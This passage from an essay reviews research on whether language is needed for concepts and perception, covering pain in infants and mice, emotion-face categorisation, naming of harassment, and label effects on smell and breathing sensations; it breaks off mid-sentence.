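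When a task force was revising the definition of pain, Aydede and others warned it against simply changing "described in terms of" to "perceived as", because a newborn may feel pain without perceiving it as damage. In August 2019 the task force published a draft that called pain an "aversive" experience "typically caused by, or resembling that caused by" injury. Raja and colleagues report that 808 people from 46 countries responded, of whom 41.7% were satisfied and 41.5% dissatisfied. The task force then restored "unpleasant", which is easier to understand and translate, and "associated with", but kept "resembling". Under the revised definition, the migraine mice would count as being in pain if what they felt resembled the pain of an injury.

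The task force also changed the note about learning. The 1979 version described people learning to apply the word, while the 2020 version has them "learn the concept of pain". Some commenters on the draft asked what this meant for newborns and infants. The new note no longer assumes that learning about pain means learning a word, but it doesn't settle whether a creature without language can have the concept.

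Cohen, Weisman and Quintner, in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*, ask who decides whether an experience resembles the pain of an injury. A patient may be sure his back is damaged when his doctor can find no damage. They propose that pain must be associated with nociception, the body's signalling of harm, and that the clinician should judge whether this is present. Their proposal would work the same way for people who can and can't speak, because it would not depend on anyone's report. But it would let a doctor overrule a patient who says he is in pain, which the 1979 committee had tried to prevent.

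### Recognising pain in others

Wittgenstein thought that, in the ordinary sense of "know", we very often know when someone else is in pain, and he challenged his readers to try to doubt it in a real case. *Pain priors, polyeidism, and predictive power* (Borg, Fisher and colleagues, 2021) quotes the philosopher John McDowell, who holds that we can be aware of another person's pain itself and not merely of behaviour that stands in for it. This is plausible for a friend who has just shut her hand in a door, but less so for a mouse, whose pain the students needed an hour of training to recognise.

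Whether observers recognise pain depends partly on what they think pain is. In one experiment that Borg and colleagues describe, people read about an ice skater who had badly damaged her wrist but said that it did not hurt. Most judged that she had no pain, so they were treating pain as a feeling. Other studies suggest that people sometimes treat it as a condition of the body part. An observer who thinks of pain this way will be quick to attribute it to someone with a wound and slow to attribute it to someone without one. A patient who can speak can correct the mistake when asked, but a baby cannot.

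Listeners can recognise a type of cry without knowing what the person feels. Anikin, Bååth and Persson (2017), in *Human Non-linguistic Vocal Repertoire*, point out that listeners in some studies confidently called a sound a scream or a laugh but hesitated to say what emotion was behind it. People are generally good at recognising sounds of pain, and even listeners in very isolated communities can recognise emotions in Westerners' wordless sounds more often than by chance. But many studies used actors trying to convey one particular feeling, whereas someone in a real fight may be frightened, angry and hurt at once. Anikin and colleagues instead used 260 recordings of real events from social media, including injuries.

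Natural cries do not depend on language or on most of the brain. Infants born deaf laugh and moan like other infants, and so do some born without most of the brain, because circuits in the brain stem control these sounds. Even a genuine cry therefore does not show whether the infant recognises what is happening to it.

Without a verbal report, observers can also see pain where there is none. According to *Repeated touch and needle-prick stimulation in the neonatal period*, newborns' scores on pain scales rise when someone touches them, and one study found that routine handling changed their skin conductance as much as a heel prick did. A nurse who scores a baby only during a blood test may therefore be measuring its response to handling. The remedy is to score the same baby during harmless touch as well, as Fabrizi and colleagues did when they measured brain activity. In mice, sleep, grooming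 and illness each produce some of the same facial signs as pain. The British organisation NC3Rs, in its guide *Mouse grimace scale*, tells laboratory staff to score only awake animals and to watch each one for a short time to avoid scoring a passing expression.

Observers also miss pain. The students who scored the mice did so more often than they saw pain where there was none. Mice with damaged nerves, which probably cause lasting pain, had no pain face. Langford and colleagues suggest that the pain might come in attacks that the photographs missed, although a clip on the paw of the injured side did not produce a pain face either. Most kinds of very brief pain also produced no clear pain face. Mice may be able to hide pain for a short time, which would help them because a mouse that looks hurt may attract predators. *Widespread nociceptive maps in the human neonatal somatosensory cortex*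 describes newborns' reflexes as exaggerated and disorganised, and a baby may fail to pull its foot away from whatever is hurting it. An observer could take the lack of a purposeful withdrawal to mean that the baby was not in pain, or a large movement to mean that the pain was extreme.

Painkillers can help test whether a behaviour is a sign of pain, but only if they work in the species. Barr and Elwood (2024), in *Effects of Acetic Acid and Morphine in Shore Crabs*, found that crabs rubbed a leg injected with acid and held it off the floor, and that morphine did not stop them. They conclude that morphine is not a painkiller for crabs, and still count the rubbing as evidence of pain. They may be right, but if a drug's success counts as evidence for pain, its failure should count at least a little against pain, unless independent evidence shows that the drug doesn't work in crabs.

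Two reasonable measures of pain can also disagree. Langford and colleagues gave paracetamol to mice with an inflamed paw. The drug reduced the pain face by more than half, but the mice pulled the paw away from a light touch just as readily. In a person, this could mean that the drug eased a constant ache but not the tenderness, and a doctor could find out by asking.

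## Behaviour: telling actions and expressions apart without words for them

Someone who smells sour milk may wrinkle her nose in disgust, and someone who finds a scratch on her car may scowl in anger. English has separate words for these two emotions, but Yucatec Maya, a language of southern Mexico, has no separate everyday words for them. In *Categorical perception of emotional facial expressions does not require lexical categories*, Sauter, Le Guen and Haun (2011) used this difference to test whether people need the words to see disgusted and angry faces as two different kinds.

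Native speakers of German and of Yucatec Maya first named facial expressions in their own words. The German speakers used different words for anger and disgust, and the Maya speakers did not. Both groups then took the usual comparison test for categorical perception, with a delay before each pair appeared, using a series of faces that changed gradually from one expression to another.

Both groups showed a category effect, which was as large for the Maya speakers as for the Germans, and as large for expressions that a language did not name separately as for those that it did. If people saw two kinds of face only because they silently named them, the Maya speakers should have shown no effect for anger and disgust. They could have used phrases instead, since speakers often add a modifier where their language lacks a basic word, as Anikin and colleagues point out. But it would be surprising if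 improvised phrases worked as well as two everyday words.

Sauter, Le Guen and Haun take the result to support the view that emotions are evolved mechanisms. The evidence doesn't establish this, because adults have seen many angry and disgusted faces, and learning can sharpen the boundary between them without words. Sauter (2018), in *Is there a role for language in emotion perception?*, cites computer models that had only visual information about faces and still showed categorical perception.

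### Seven-month-olds

Infants have had much less practice with faces, and they have no words for emotions. In *Pre-verbal infants perceive emotional facial expressions categorically*, Cong, Junge and colleagues (2018) tested 34 Dutch infants aged about seven months on faces with expressions ranging from happiness to fear.

Infants cannot say where happiness ends and fear begins, so the researchers asked adults. They blended photographs of a woman looking happy and looking afraid into 11 images, and 62 adults labelled each one "happiness" or "fear". The adults chose "happiness" for the fourth image 84% of the time and for the fifth only 36% of the time, which put the boundary between those two images. In a comparison task, 33 students were right 77% of the time on the pair that crossed the boundary and 65% of the time on the other pairs. Photographs of a second woman produced a blurred boundary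 and no such advantage, so the infants saw only the first woman.

Each infant saw one face repeatedly until the infant's interest had dropped by more than half. Then the old face appeared next to a new one, two steps away in the series. Infants usually look longer at something new, so a longer look at the new face suggests that they can tell the two apart. Half of the infants started with a fearful face and half with a happy one.

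Cong and colleagues expected the infants to prefer the new face only when it came from the other category. They also mention evidence that infants look less at fearful faces than at happy ones. The table compares the results with two simple predictions. In the last column, the prediction is that infants prefer both new faces and happier ones, so the two preferences cancel out when the new face is the less happy of the pair.

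| Old face | New face | Longer look at the new face? | Prediction if infants see two categories | Prediction if infants like new faces and happier faces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fearful | Fearful | No | No | No |
| Fearful | Happy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Happy | Happy | No | No | Yes |
| Happy | Fearful | No | Yes | No |

Each prediction matches three of the four rows. Infants who saw two categories and also preferred the happy one would produce all four results, so Cong and colleagues may well be right. But each row comes from only 17 infants, and a 2001 study that they set out to repeat found the opposite pattern, a preference only after the happy face. The 2001 study showed the first face only four times, whereas infants in the new study took about nine viewings on average to lose interest, so the earlier infants may not have had time to tire of the fearful face.

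A bigger limitation is that happiness is pleasant and fear is not, so an infant could sort these faces by pleasantness without distinguishing one emotion from another. The earlier infant studies that Cong and colleagues review have the same problem, because they all compared happiness with an unpleasant emotion.

### The view that words help to build emotions

*The role of language in emotion* (Lindquist, MacCormack and Shablack, 2015) defends a theory that predicts this limit. It holds that people construct emotions by combining feelings from the body, information from the other senses, and knowledge about kinds of emotion, as sodium and chlorine combine to make table salt. Someone without that knowledge would therefore see only that another person felt good or bad.

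Words matter on this theory because cases of one emotion have so little in common. An angry person may shout, scowl or smile, and their heart may or may not beat faster. A child who hears "angry" on all these occasions has a reason to group them. Lindquist, MacCormack and Shablack describe the word as the "glue" that holds the concept together, and think that people still rely on it as adults.

In some experiments, people repeated a word such as "anger" aloud 30 times, until it briefly seemed to lose its meaning. They were then slower and less accurate at judging whether two scowling faces matched. In another study, English speakers and Herero speakers from the Himba people of Namibia sorted photographs of six expressions into piles. The English speakers made fairly distinct piles for the six emotions. The Herero speakers grouped the faces differently, but in much the same way as each other,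 so they had probably understood the task.

Similar evidence comes from animals. *Semantic dementia patients and the face-sorting task*, a note to Lisa Feldman Barrett's book *How Emotions Are Made*, reports that chimpanzees and rhesus macaques could tell negative faces of their own species from neutral ones, but had great difficulty telling one negative face from another.

The evidence the theory's defenders cite most comes from semantic dementia, a brain disease that gradually destroys people's knowledge of what words mean. In *Emotion Perception, but not Affect Perception, Is Impaired With Semantic Memory Loss*, Lindquist, Gendron and colleagues (2014) studied three patients whose vision and general reasoning were largely intact. They asked the patients to sort photographs of people posing anger, disgust, fear, sadness, happiness or no emotion into whatever piles seemed meaningful.

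Patient EG made three piles, which he called "happy", "nothing" and "rough". The other two patients, FZ and CP, made four piles each. CP called hers "funny/happy", "regular", "not up" and "really not up at all". Of the 44 healthy older adults, 42 made at least six piles.

FZ and CP then sorted the faces again with various kinds of help. The researchers counted an error whenever a face was placed in a pile where most faces showed a different expression.

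| Task | FZ's errors | CP's errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sort freely | 44% | 39% |
| Sort into six numbered piles | 39% | 39% |
| Match faces to six example photographs | 19% | 22% |
| Sort under six emotion words | 31% | 36% |
| Sort by whose face it is | 0% | 0% |

The patients did much better with a photograph to match, and EG matched every face correctly, so they could see that a scowl differs from a wrinkled nose. Without the photographs, they did not treat the two as different kinds. Lindquist and colleagues conclude that people need knowledge about emotions to see anger or disgust in a face, and that without it they see only whether the expression is pleasant. CP asked, "What is anger?", but the words seem to have helped FZ a little.

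### Sauter's reply

Sauter objects that the patients may have made more errors simply because they made fewer piles. The arithmetic supports her. FZ and CP had 36 faces to sort, including six for each of four unpleasant emotions. Someone who put all 24 unpleasant faces in one pile would make at least 18 errors out of 36, or 50%. With two piles for the unpleasant faces, the minimum is 12 errors. CP mixed up 13 unpleasant faces, so she did almost as well as anyone could with four piles in total.

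The task with numbered piles partly answers this objection, because CP used all six piles and still got 39% of the faces wrong. But the healthy adults did not do that task, and they sorted a larger set of 120 faces in the free sort, so the comparison with FZ and CP is uneven. The healthy adults also made nearly eight piles on average for six expressions. Sauter thinks someone should repeat the study with photographs that healthy people reliably sort as intended.

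The patients had also lost more than words, because semantic dementia damages knowledge itself. The study therefore tests whether people need concepts to sort faces more than whether they need labels. Stroke patients who have trouble retrieving what they know are more informative about labels. Souter, Lindquist and Jefferies (2021), in *Impaired emotion perception and categorization in semantic aphasia*, gave similar sorting tasks to seven such patients and 33 healthy people. The patients sorted only 35% of the faces correctly without help. When the researchers labelled the piles with emotion words, the patients improved by about 20 percentage points and the healthy people by about 10.

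This suggests that a word helps people to reach knowledge they already have, but it does not show that they need the word. The patients who improved could have been relying on something else that the word brought to mind. Practice might also explain some of the improvement, since everyone sorted by words after doing the earlier tasks, though it would not easily explain why the patients gained more. The instruction to make "meaningful" piles is also open to doubt, because only 22 of the 33 healthy people sorted the faces by emotion at first, while nine sorted them by person.

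In semantic dementia, greater loss of words also does not always go with greater difficulty recognising emotions. The disease usually affects one side of the brain more than the other, and damage on the left tends to cause a greater loss of vocabulary. *A tale of two hemispheres* compares 12 patients with mainly left-sided damage and 10 with mainly right-sided damage. The right-sided group had more trouble recognising happiness and anger, and still had more trouble with anger after the researchers allowed for differences in knowledge of meanings.

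The best evidence that labels play a role may be LEW, a man who had trouble finding words after a stroke. In 1999 Roberson, Davidoff and Braisby reported that he did much like healthy people at picking the odd face out of a set and at judging whether two faces were the same, but sorted faces into piles in an unusual way. They concluded that people can judge likeness without language but need it to form or use categories. LEW also sorted colours badly, whereas RDS, the man who could name few colours, sorted them nearly normally. LEW may have sorted worse because he had lost more language, since RDS had trouble mainly with colour names. But with only one patient of each kind, other effects of their strokes could also explain the difference.

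Sauter also disputes the experiments on healthy people. As with colours, verbal interference removes the category effect for faces only when people can predict the interference. In another experiment, people learned to recognise chimpanzee expressions with or without names for them. Afterwards, neither group was better at telling apart pairs from different categories than pairs from the same one. Sauter accepts that words may influence the judgement people make after seeing a face.

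The two sides mostly test different abilities. Sauter, Le Guen and Haun measured how easily people tell similar faces apart, while Lindquist and colleagues asked people to sort faces into kinds. A Maya speaker might see a sharp boundary between anger and disgust and still put both in one pile. The Maya result is therefore good evidence that people can see a boundary between two unpleasant expressions without words for them, but it leaves open whether they need the words to sort. Sauter suggests giving LEW's whole set of tasks to healthy speakers of languages that lack the words, which would settle that question.

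### Actions and social relations

Infants can group actions before they know any verbs. Shannon Pruden and colleagues tested this in 2013 using the path of a movement, meaning where something goes relative to something else.

Infants watched clips of an animated character moving in relation to a fixed object. The character took the same path in every clip but moved in a different way each time. It might go around the object spinning in one clip and hopping in the next. The researchers then showed two new clips. In both, the character moved in a way the infants had not seen, but it took the familiar path in one and a new path in the other.

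Infants aged 10 to 12 months responded differently to the two clips, so they had picked out the path from everything else that varied. This grouping broke down when the researchers removed the fixed object, so the infants had grouped a relation between two things rather than just remembered a shape traced on the screen. A further experiment suggested that hearing a word can guide infants towards the category, so words may help with a grouping that older infants can make without them.

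Infants near their first birthday understand some words, but they are unlikely to know "around" or "past", and the clips did not require them to. Their grouping also covered only one cartoon character, which is much less than seeing what a child and a horse have in common when both go around a tree.

Animals that live in groups have to keep track of the relationships between others. Female baboons inherit a rank close to their mother's, so whole families rank above or below other families. In 2003 Thore Bergman and colleagues used recordings of quarrels to test whether wild baboons in Botswana recognise rank both within and between families. In a quarrel the dominant baboon gives threatening grunts and the subordinate screams, so a listener can tell from the voices who is winning.

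The researchers played a female one of three kinds of quarrel between other members of her group:

- A higher-ranking female threatened a lower-ranking one, as usual.
- A lower-ranking female threatened a higher-ranking member of her own family.
- A lower-ranking female threatened a higher-ranking member of a different family.

Baboons reacted most strongly to hearing a rank reversal between families, which is more serious because it can change the position of many relatives at once. Bergman and colleagues conclude that baboons classify others by individual rank and by family at the same time.

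The listener did not need to have seen the quarrel, so she had to draw on what she already knew about the two callers, which takes more than telling voices apart. But she might know many facts about particular pairs, such as which females sit together, without having any general idea of a family. One way to test this would be to let baboons watch two newly arrived females groom each other, then see whether the baboons treat the newcomers as relatives and expect them to rank close together.

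### A painful movement and its relatives

People also sort their own movements into categories, and those categories can affect what they are afraid to do. In *Generalization of pain-related avoidance behavior based on de novo categorical knowledge*, Glogan, Gatzounis and colleagues (2022) tested two groups of healthy volunteers who moved a robotic arm. The groups learned to sort the same kind of arm movements into different categories. Then one movement often caused pain, another caused it less often, and a third never did.

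In the last stage, the volunteers could make new movements, none of which hurt. They feared and avoided the new movement that belonged to the same category as the painful one, although the two did not feel alike. Which movement they avoided depended on the categories they had learned. The two groups differed only in that training, so physical likeness between the movements cannot explain the result.

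How the volunteers learned the categories matters for the question about words. If a trainer attaches even a bare label such as "A" or "B" to each category, fear could spread through the label. If a trainer only marks each answer right or wrong, adults can still make up their own names ("the forward ones"). Glogan and colleagues show that fear can spread from one movement to another through a learned category, but an experiment on adults who are free to talk to themselves cannot show that the category works without a name. Adding verbal interference in the last stage would help test this.

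A follow-up, *Generalization of Costly Pain-Related Avoidance Based on Real-Life Categorical Knowledge*, is even less suited to this question. Its 40 participants used a joystick to carry out activities from two familiar categories, gardening and cleaning. This is closer to the experience of a patient who hurts her back while digging and then avoids weeding. But everyone knows the words "gardening" and "cleaning", so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the category from the effect of its name.

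### Conduct that people met before it had a name

In these experiments, the researchers chose the categories. Outside the laboratory, people sometimes live with a pattern of behaviour for years before anyone names it. The philosopher Miranda Fricker discusses an example in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), drawing on a memoir by the journalist Susan Brownmiller.

Carmita Wood worked for eight years in a laboratory at Cornell University. A senior scientist there would brush against her breasts while reaching for papers, and after a Christmas party he cornered her in a lift and kissed her. She started using the stairs to avoid him. She developed pains in her back and neck, asked for a transfer, did not get one, and left. When she applied for unemployment benefit, an investigator asked why she had given up her job. She was ashamed and did not know how to describe what had happened, so she said her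 reasons were personal. The office turned down her claim.

Wood later told her story to a group of women at Cornell, and they found that every one of them had been through something similar. They began planning a public meeting and needed a phrase for the posters. They considered "sexual intimidation" and "sexual coercion", among others, but wanted a term that covered both subtle and blatant behaviour, and somebody suggested "harassment".

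Fricker thinks that Wood suffered from a gap in her society's shared concepts. Such gaps arise, she argues, because some groups have little influence on the ideas that everyone uses to make sense of their lives. Neither Wood nor the scientist properly understood how he was treating her, but only Wood was worse off for it. On Fricker's account, Wood could not fully understand her experience without the concept, let alone explain it to an official.

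In "Two Kinds of Unknowing" (2011), Rebecca Mason replies that women who had no accepted term for this treatment could still know perfectly well what was happening to them, and may have had their own ways of discussing it. The people who failed to understand were those with the power to do something about it. Gaile Pohlhaus and Kristie Dotson made related arguments in 2012. Pohlhaus holds that powerful people sometimes refuse to learn concepts that others have already worked out. Fricker has since accepted that a group may understand its experience well and still be unable to get it across to outsiders.

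Some details of the story favour Mason. Shame would explain Wood's answer to the investigator at least as well as a failure to understand would. The women at Cornell also recognised that their experiences were of one kind before they settled on a name, and they rejected several names because they did not fit. They could hardly have judged that without some grasp of what the name was meant to cover.

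This counts against the claim that each concept requires its own word, but not against the claim that a thinker needs some language, because the women discovered what they had in common by talking. Wood's use of the stairs doesn't show much either, because she was avoiding one man, and a person or an animal can do that without thinking of his behaviour as an example of anything.

Another of Fricker's cases supports her better. Wendy Sanford, also in Brownmiller's memoir, became depressed after her son was born, and both she and her husband blamed her for it. She heard a discussion of postnatal depression at a meeting of women, and in less than an hour she came to see her condition as something that happened to many mothers. Until then she had lacked a word for it and had also had the wrong explanation. But the discussion gave her facts about other women as well as a name, and the same facts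 without the name might have changed her mind just as quickly.

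## Adding a name and measuring what changes

Wendy Sanford got a name and new facts together, but experimenters can test the effect of a name by itself. They give the name to one group and not to another, while both groups see, smell or feel the same things.

If the groups then behave differently, the name may have changed people's reports, their decisions or their perception. Suppose the woman at the cupboard now knows that the smell is cloves. Her report changes if she calls the smell sharp when she used to call it warm. Her decision changes if she now puts a doubtful jar with the cloves, although the jar smells the same to her as before. Her perception changes if the cloves smell different to her. Nobody else can check that directly, but it should affect which smells she can tell apart. If cloves and allspice now smell less alike to her, she should mix them up less often, even in a test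 where she describes neither.

### The label-feedback hypothesis

The psychologist Gary Lupyan proposed the label-feedback hypothesis, which holds that a name affects perception while a person is looking, smelling or touching. It works roughly like this:

1. A child hears "chair" in the company of many different chairs. The word becomes linked strongly to what chairs have in common, such as a seat and a back, and only weakly to the colour or scratches of any one chair.
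2. Later, the sight of a chair brings the word to mind, often without the person saying it.
3. The word strengthens the features linked to it in the person's current view of the chair. This return signal is the "feedback".
4. For a moment, the chair looks more typical than it is.

If this is right, a shared name should make things seem more alike (assimilation), because the word strengthens the same features in each, and different names should make them seem more different (accentuation). Lupyan's *Some Past and Present Projects*, a summary of his research, reports that people who call a chair "chair" find it harder to remember later whether they have seen that particular chair. The hypothesis predicts this, but so does the simpler explanation that people remembered the word and not the details.

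The hypothesis does not imply that people need a name to have a category. Under the hypothesis, the effect is also temporary, which is why researchers test it with verbal interference.

### Friendly and hostile aliens

In 2007 Lupyan, David Rakison and James McClelland tested whether names help people learn new categories. Adults saw pictures of invented aliens and had to learn which to approach and which to avoid. They found out after each choice whether they were right, and some also got a nonsense word for that kind of alien. The feedback already contained everything they needed, but people who got the words learned faster. In a second experiment, some people got a location for each kind instead of a word. Words helped more than a location or no cue.

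Suffill, van Paridon and Lupyan (2024), in *Mind Melds*, describe two ways names might help. A learner given two names knows to look for two kinds, and a name may also draw attention to the features that distinguish one kind from the other. Everyone in the alien experiment already knew there were two kinds, so only the attention to features could explain the result.

Suffill and colleagues tested how names affect the way people group shapes that anyone could separate by eye. They had 129 students arrange irregular shapes from two families on a screen, placing similar ones close together. Beforehand, one group had practised matching the shapes while a voice said "a talp" or "a gek", another had practised while hearing bursts of white noise of the same length and volume, and a third had no practice. All three groups tended to separate the families, but the students who had heard names did so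 more sharply, and arranged the shapes more like one another, than those who had heard noise.

This was a change in decision, since the students chose where to put the shapes. The experiment could not have detected a change in perception, because both groups that practised matched the shapes correctly 98% of the time, which left almost no room for improvement.

Attempts to repeat the alien result have had mixed success. *Are Redundant Labels Helpful during Category Learning* (Kaicher, Markman and Gwilliams, 2026) reran the 2007 study's second experiment online with adults, and those who received names did not learn faster. FORRT's public database of replications, in its entry for the 2007 study, *Language is not Just for Talking*, lists this as the only attempt and counts it as a failure.

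*The facilitating effect of redundant linguistic labels on concept formation* describes a version of the experiment in which people steered a diver towards harmless fish and away from dangerous ones, and presents the results as further evidence that redundant names help people form concepts. In another version, some people read a nonsense word for each category, while others saw a distinctive movement instead. Those who read the words did better by the end of training, but had only a slight advantage in a later test without words.

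Names may help people learn some categories and hinder them with others. In the computer model in *Linguistic Overhypotheses in Category Learning*, a name leads the learner to expect a certain kind of category, which speeds learning if the expectation is right and slows it if not. For example, someone who expects things with the same name to share a shape may take longer to learn categories that differ only in texture. The sound of a nonsense word can also give a hint. "Foove" may sound round and "crelch" pointy, so a careful experimenter varies which word goes with which category.

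### Do named aliens look different?

*Labels Facilitate Categorical Perception Effects during Novel Category Learning*, by Mertens, Colunga and Kim, tested whether names also change how well people tell aliens apart. The aliens differed only in the stripes of one eye, which were roughly vertical on friendly aliens and roughly horizontal on hostile ones. All 41 students learned the difference from feedback, and about half also heard a name, "gowachi" or "havnori", after each choice.

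Before, during and after this training, the students saw pairs of aliens for a fifth of a second and judged whether the two were identical. The table shows how often they noticed a difference in the direction of the stripes. The physical differences were equally large in both columns.

| Group | Aliens of different kinds | Aliens of the same kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heard names | 80% | 76% |
| Heard no names | 78.8% | 78.6% |

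Only the students who heard names showed a category effect. They scored about one point better than the others on aliens of different kinds and nearly three points worse on aliens of the same kind. So the effect came more from assimilation than from accentuation, although both changes were small.

In the students who heard names, brain activity patterns recorded during the learning task became more alike for aliens of the same kind, relative to aliens of different kinds. The groups differed significantly only from about half a second after an alien appeared. Mertens and colleagues therefore think that the names probably affected a stage at which people work out which kind they are seeing, and not the early stages of vision.

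The accuracy scores could therefore reflect a change in how students decided on an answer. A student who sees two aliens briefly and thinks "one gowachi, one havnori" has a good reason to answer "different" without having seen the stripes any more clearly. The study was also exploratory, and Mertens and colleagues chose to test the direction of the stripes because names had helped with direction but not spacing in their earlier work.

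Mertens and colleagues note that in experiments like these, people who are not given names for the items usually catch up with those who are. This fits the claim that words help thought but are not necessary for it, although adults may invent names themselves.

### The same smell under another name

Names strongly affect how people describe smells. Rachel Herz and Julia von Clef called a mixture of two acids either "parmesan cheese" or "vomit", and the name changed people's ratings of its pleasantness so much that Herz and von Clef described the effect as an illusion. In another study, people smelled a chemical called either "ripe banana" or "paint thinner", and their bodies also reacted differently depending on the name. So the name changed more than what people said, but an unpleasant word might produce a bodily reaction even with nothing to smell.

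A single chemical can plausibly smell like several things, whereas foods such as garlic, honey and cantaloupe each have a correct name. Cormiea (2021), in *Interactions with Language in Human Olfactory Perception*, used 16 real foods of this kind. On three different days, twenty people judged how similar the foods smelled by dragging icons closer together or further apart on a screen. The foods were in bottles labelled only with numbers on the first day, and with numbers and names on the second. On the third day the bottles had names but were sealed, so people had to imagine the smells.

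People judged the smells differently once they knew the names, although Cormiea had asked them to consider only the smells. The best prediction of their judgements on the second day weighted their judgements without names at 0.55 and their judgements from names alone at 0.45. When three new groups each did one of the tasks, those weights were 0.39 and 0.61.

The names moved people's answers about halfway towards what they already believed about the foods. This is sensible, since someone unsure how similar two bottles smell can use the knowledge that garlic and honey are nothing alike. A simple mixture of smell and belief did not explain everything, because part of the change it failed to predict was consistent from person to person. Cormiea thinks people also drew on other knowledge about the foods, such as their colour or where a shop keeps them.

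To test perception, Cormiea and Fischer chose the smells of brown sugar and black pepper because people rated them as much less alike once they knew the names. If the names had really made them smell more different, people who knew the names should have found them easier to tell apart.

The test used nine mixtures, running from pure brown sugar to pure pepper in equal steps. Each person compared 108 samples with the two reference bottles, and half the people knew what those bottles contained. People differ in which mixture smells equally like both, so the researchers lined up each person's curve of answers at that point before combining the curves. Without this step, a group of precise people with different midpoints would have looked imprecise.

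With 46 people in each group, the steepness of the combined curve was 0.404 for those who did not know the names and 0.402 for those who did. Both groups improved slightly during the session, and knowing the names did not speed up the improvement.

This is good evidence that a name can change the report without changing how well people tell two smells apart. But Cormiea and Fischer tested only one pair of smells, and the change in similarity ratings came from other groups of people. The group without names still had the letters A and B. The experiment also tested only accentuation, but the label-feedback hypothesis also predicts that two jars of pepper will become harder to tell apart once both are called "pepper".

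### Learning which smells go together

Learning a new category of smells is a different task from telling two smells apart, and invented words might help with it. In 2021 Norbert Vanek, Márton Sóskuthy and Asifa Majid trained people for four days to categorise smells while they heard invented words. The words matched the smells about 81% of the time for one group and 25% for the other. The first group learned the categories better. This comparison cannot show whether words help, because the mismatched words may have confused the second group.

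A follow-up included a group that heard no words. Eighty Chinese speakers who also spoke English smelled odour pens in sets of three, such as banana, pear and pineapple, and had to learn which of two smells counted as more like the third. The right answer was arbitrary, so they could learn it only from feedback. Three groups of 20 heard invented words that sounded Chinese, English or Georgian, which none of them knew. Everyone then took a test without words.

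| Words during training | Correct on the first day | Correct in the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48% | 68% |
| Chinese-sounding | 45% | 68% |
| English-sounding | 44% | 69% |
| Georgian-sounding | 47% | 77% |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. The data were almost seven times more likely if Chinese-sounding words made no difference than if they did. For English-sounding words, the ratio was about four. The Georgian result was inconclusive. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

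The group given no names went from guessing to 68%, so people can learn arbitrary groupings of smells without being given names for them. But the participants could still have used words they already knew, such as "banana" and "peppermint".

An experiment on touch came closer to testing perception. In 2018 Miller and colleagues had people feel patterns of vibration while hearing invented words. After a week, people were better at telling apart patterns that had been paired with fairly consistent words, but not those paired with inconsistent words. As in Vanek's first experiment, the comparison was with unreliable words. But this experiment measured how well people told patterns apart, so it counts against the claim that names never affect this ability.

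### Names in the brain's smell areas

*Neuroscience News' Naming Scents* describes a 2024 study by Masako Okamoto and colleagues. People sniffed minty and citrusy smells in a powerful brain scanner, and each smell had a two-word name such as "mint-menthol" or "eucalyptus-menthol". Afterwards they smelled pairs and rated how different the two smells were. They rated identical smells as more different when the names differed. In half of the pairs tested, identical smells with different names also produced different activity in the piriform cortex, part of the primary olfactory cortex.

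This seems to conflict with Cormiea and Fischer's result, because the names affected one of the first parts of the cortex to process smells. But activity there may reflect the word as well as the smell. Cormiea cites earlier scans in which the piriform cortex responded when people only read words related to smells. Beiersdorfer, Rothermel and Lohr (2024), in *Human olfaction*, summarise recordings from single neurons, some of which responded to a smell and also to related pictures and text. Okamoto and colleagues may therefore have detected a response to the name alongside an unchanged response to the smell. They could distinguish the activity produced by different smells for only one pair, so their method was not very sensitive to the smells themselves.

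Cormiea and Fischer suggest that people tell smells apart using early stages of processing, which closely reflect the chemistry, and judge similarity using later stages that also draw on knowledge. *Single‐Neuron Responses to Odor‐Related Words in the Human Amygdala* cites single-neuron recordings that give this some support. Piriform neurons mainly encoded which chemical was present, while activity in the amygdala and hippocampus reflected how the smell seemed to the person. However, damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a later stage, impairs people's ability to tell smells apart, so the division is not strict.

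The results are compatible if names mainly affect how people judge and describe smells. A name might also change the experience of a smell in a way that a discrimination test does not detect. Nobody can tell two identical samples apart by smell, but one might still seem fresher to someone reading "eucalyptus". Researchers cannot tell from a rating alone whether the experience changed or only the person's report of it.

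### Breathing loads called A and B

Smells come from outside the body, so an experimenter can check whether two jars hold the same thing. Sensations from inside the body are harder to check and often vague, so people might rely more on categories to judge them. Petersen, Schroijen and colleagues tested this in *Categorical interoception* with 62 healthy people, who breathed in through valves of six strengths, or loads, each 40% harder to breathe through than the one before. After two breaths, people rated how intense and how unpleasant the sensation was.

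Everyone began with the loads in order, labelled "Load 1" to "Load 6". The control group kept these labels throughout. The other group learned that the three weakest loads belonged to category A and the three strongest to category B, so their labels became A1, A2, A3, B1, B2 and B3. In the last part, both groups received the loads in random order.

Both groups therefore had a label for every load, but the labels grouped the loads differently, so the experiment doesn't compare named sensations with nameless ones. An experimenter could have imposed the same grouping without words, for example by showing a blue light with the three weakest loads and a yellow light with the others.

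Petersen and colleagues calculated how much stronger each load felt than the one below it. If someone rated one load at 30 and the next at 36, the felt increase was 20%, while the load itself had increased by 40%. Compared with the control group, assimilation would make the felt increases within A and within B smaller, and accentuation would make the felt increase from the third load to the fourth larger.

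Grouping had no effect when the loads came in order. In random order, people who had learned the categories felt smaller increases within A and within B than across the boundary. The increases within each category also felt smaller than they had earlier. The control group did not show this pattern, but when the researchers compared the groups directly, they found no significant difference in the pattern (p = 0.56). Finding a significant pattern in only one group does not establish that the groups differ.

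Petersen and colleagues think another effect hid the difference. Strong loads felt more alike than weak ones, whether or not people had learned the categories. A narrower comparison supports assimilation, since the increases within category A felt smaller to people who had learned the categories than to the control group. But the p-values were 0.036 for intensity and 0.047 for unpleasantness, just below the usual 0.05 threshold, and the researchers had run several tests.

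Learning the categories produced no accentuation compared with the control group. People who had learned them rated the weak loads higher and the strong loads lower than the control group did, so the two categories ended up closer together. The labels "A" and "B" don't suggest that a sensation is mild or severe, and more meaningful labels might push ratings in a particular direction.

### Measuring confusion

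Someone who knows that a load belongs to category A may adjust their rating to suit. In a second experiment, Petersen and colleagues therefore used two measures that are harder to adjust deliberately. One was how fast people breathed in, which a device recorded. Thirty people learned eight loads, labelled A1 to A4 and B1 to B4. Their speed changed less between neighbouring loads in the same category than between neighbouring loads on either side of the category boundary, so the effect appeared in behaviour as well as in ratings. But people saw each load's label before they breathed, so they may have prepared for an "A" breath or a "B" breath.

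People then breathed through the loads in random order without seeing the labels, and typed the label they thought was right. The researchers measured how often people confused two loads, i and j, with this formula:

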